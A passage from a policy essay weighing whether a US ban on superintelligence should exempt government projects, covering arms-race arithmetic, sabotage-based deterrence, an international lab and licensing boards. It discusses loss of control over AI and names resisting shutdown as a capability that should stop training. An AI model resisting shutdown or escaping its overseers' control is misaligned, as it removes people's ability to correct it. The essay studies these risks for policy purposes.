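People who favour a race argue that rivals will not stop, and that if China builds superintelligence while the United States obeys its own ban, the danger will remain and China will hold the technology instead of the United States. The bill, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would partly address this by making it American policy to use export controls, as well as agreements, to prevent superintelligence abroad. Restrictions on chips could slow China's developers but probably wouldn't stop them for good.

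The argument's strength depends mostly on how likely a rival is to go ahead alone and how likely any builder is to lose control. Suppose an American project would certainly finish first and every builder has the same chance of losing control. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Chance that China builds it if the US does not | Chance that a builder loses control | If the US races: loss of control | If the US abstains: loss of control | If the US abstains: China controls it |
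|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 45% |

When losing control is unlikely, racing is better if Chinese control would be more than a ninth as bad as losing control, and many people would think it was. When the chance of losing control and the chance that China goes ahead anyway are both 50 per cent, racing is better only if Chinese control would be worse than losing control, which could mean human extinction. If the chance that China goes ahead rises to 90 per cent, racing is again the better choice. The calculation leaves out the good that a superintelligence under American control might do, which would strengthen the case for racing, and the chance that the United States would lose the race, which would weaken it.

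Someone who wants an exempt project therefore has to believe either that control would be fairly easy or that China would almost certainly build superintelligence alone. The evidence for either belief is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if developers let AI automate AI research at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They also expect competition to make officials accept risks they would otherwise refuse. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

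### Deterrence instead of a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a useful test of the case for an exemption because it takes the Chinese threat seriously and still opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts.

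Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival whether the Americans controlled the result or lost control of it. China would therefore try to stop the project. It could recruit an insider to tamper with the training, hack the cooling system or, in the extreme, fire missiles at the data centre. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying a data centre would give little protection because insiders could still sabotage it, and construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars.

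If this theory is right, an exempt superintelligence project would invite an attack and might never finish. The theory also partly addresses the fear that China would ignore a ban, because the United States could sabotage a Chinese project without having a superintelligence of its own. It would need good spies and skilled hackers, who would probably want the hacking models that an exemption for defence would let them keep.

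Relying on sabotage would be dangerous, though. A government might discover a superintelligence project too late, or mistake an ordinary data centre for one and attack it. A missile strike on either country could start a war. Sabotage also only delays a project, because the other country can repair the damage and try again.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. But they also want inspections to keep deterrence stable, including some by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. If those inspections worked well enough to prevent mistaken attacks, they could probably verify a moratorium too.

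### Whether governments would keep to a pause

The Internet Governance Project doubts that a global pause could work. It argues that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust one another enough to stop, and would not let rivals inspect their best technology. Each would gain by cheating, and the others could not force a large country that cheated to comply. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the AI abilities most likely to trigger a pause, such as hacking, are the ones armies want.

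These are good reasons to doubt a voluntary global pause, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme is evidence for them. They count for less against a national ban, which Congress can impose on American companies without any other country's consent. They also don't support an exemption for the government. If governments are the most likely to cheat, a ban that exempts the government fails to address the hardest part of the problem. The Internet Governance Project itself warns against the militarisation of AI, so it would have little reason to welcome an exempt Pentagon programme.

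### One laboratory for the world

Some people would exempt a single international laboratory rather than any national one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member states would forbid advanced AI development everywhere except in the consortium's own highly secure, safety-focused facility. Members would share the benefits, and companies could still build AI for narrow purposes.

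MAGIC, a proposed multinational AI laboratory, would address the fear of rivals better than a national project would. Without competitors, the laboratory could take as long as it needed, and no member would get superintelligence before the others. But its researchers could still lose control of what they built, and the host country might seize the laboratory.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to show that governments would agree to this, and the nearest precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, policymakers have shown less interest in an international AI project than in a national one. Even so, their own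 strategy ends with the hope that, after a period of deterrence and economic growth, states might slowly develop superintelligence together under joint supervision.

An American ban doesn't have to include this exemption now. Congress could add it if the Senate ever approved a treaty to create such a laboratory. If Congress wrote the exemption today, an agency could describe its own project as the first stage of an international one.

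### Designs between a full ban and a full exemption

Permanent exemptions could let testers and defenders hold and use existing models. An agency that needed to train a new model could apply for a licence covering one named project.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a bill in 2024 that would license private developers in this way. According to *RTFB*, thezvi's blog commentary on the draft, developers of high-risk models would need separate permits for the chips, the training, the finished model and its deployment. Each permit would cover one system, and anyone who substantially changed it would have to apply again. Applicants for a training permit would have to set a maximum amount of computation, predict the model's abilities, and plan how to respond if the prediction was wrong. If an AI ban worked like this, an agency's permit to hold a hacking model would not allow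 it to train a successor.

The commentary also warns that officials could favour insiders and refuse people they disliked, because they would score each application, partly on the applicant's reputation. The risk would be even greater when the applicant and the licensing officials worked for the same President. Drafters could reduce it by writing firm minimum requirements into the statute and giving officials discretion only to refuse applications.

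Hendrycks and colleagues would rather make developers partly liable for the harm their systems cause than license AI. They argue that the best safety practices change every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. This objection to licensing is weaker for a handful of government projects than for a whole industry. Liability also works badly against a federal agency, which has sovereign immunity.

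A licence would mean little if the agency that wanted the model could grant it to itself. The nearest precedent for outside approval of secret work is probably the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide whether the government may carry out secret surveillance. From 1979 to 2012 it refused 11 of about 34,000 applications. Officials may have corrected or withdrawn weak applications, so the low number of refusals doesn't prove that the judges were careless. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges had approved those applications after hearing only the government's side.

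A board that licensed AI projects should therefore hear from an expert with a security clearance whose job is to argue against each application. It should also measure models' abilities itself, because the NSA, which sets the current threshold, might itself apply for a license. Fixed terms may not stop the President from dismissing the board's members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two dismissed members of independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued.

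The board would need to limit both computation and time. If a licence lasted six months, the national laboratory's computer would be just over halfway through the training run in case A when the licence expired, so the board could examine the model before renewing the licence. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would finish the same run within the first week, so only a limit on computation would restrain it. That limit must include the computation used to train any existing model the agency starts from. Otherwise the agency could take a company's best model and train it further while staying within the limit.

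Even a well-drafted limit on computation would weaken over time. If methods keep improving threefold each year, after two years an agency could use the same computation to achieve what once took nine times as much. A licence should therefore also list abilities, such as resisting shutdown, that would require the agency to stop training.

Current policy offers models for expiry dates and reporting requirements. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, but agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year. They must report each exception in writing within 30 days, but only to two White House advisers. The U.S. Senate bill on general intelligence is a better model. Its Pentagon committee would send Congress a report with a classified annex and publish the rest, and the committee's authority would end on 31 December 2027.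 An AI licence could work similarly. The board would publish the sponsor's name and the amount of computation, and would give the classified details to the armed services and intelligence committees before training began.

A contractor's exemption should cover only the licensed task, at a site named in the licence, and the contractor should keep no copy of the model.

### Cases A, B and C under three rules

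Under full coverage, the ban applies to every agency and contractor. A full exemption frees federal agencies and anyone working for them from the ban. The licensed design covers them all but allows six-month licences on the terms above. An applicant must show that no existing model would meet the need, and nobody can get a licence to build superintelligence.

The model's purpose matters under a licence, though the test cases so far have not specified one. Suppose the sponsor wants a model to find flaws in the software that runs power stations, and has evidence that foreign models now find flaws American ones miss.

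| | Full coverage | Full exemption | Licensed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: agency staff on the agency's computers | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful if the board approves |
| Case B: university at a national laboratory | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful if the board approves and the licence names the university |
| Case C: company in its own data centre | Unlawful | Lawful, and the company may be able to keep the model | Lawful only if the board approves the site and the company keeps no copy |
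| Who would know about a classified run | The people doing it, unless someone leaks or inspectors find it | The agency, its contractor and anyone they choose to tell | The board, its inspectors and four congressional committees, while the public would know that a licence existed |

Full coverage gives the worst result for this project, because the power stations would keep flaws that a rival could find. The full exemption allows the project, but it would also allow a superintelligence, because it applies whatever the model's purpose or capability. Under licensing, the agency in case A and the university in case B might each have a 1 in 2 chance of approval. The company's chance is perhaps 1 in 5, because the board would ask why it couldn't do the work at a government site.

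The board would probably refuse a licence if the sponsor instead wanted the same model for safety research, because the researchers could study a large model that a company had already trained. An applicant who wanted to beat China to superintelligence could not get a licence.

An agency could still lie to the board, getting a licence for a cybersecurity model and then training past the limit, or a president might order a project to start without a licence. The courts would be no better able to stop either than under full coverage. But inspectors could compare the licensed computation with the chips in use and the electricity they consumed. In case C, they would have to arrive before training began, since the run could be over within days.
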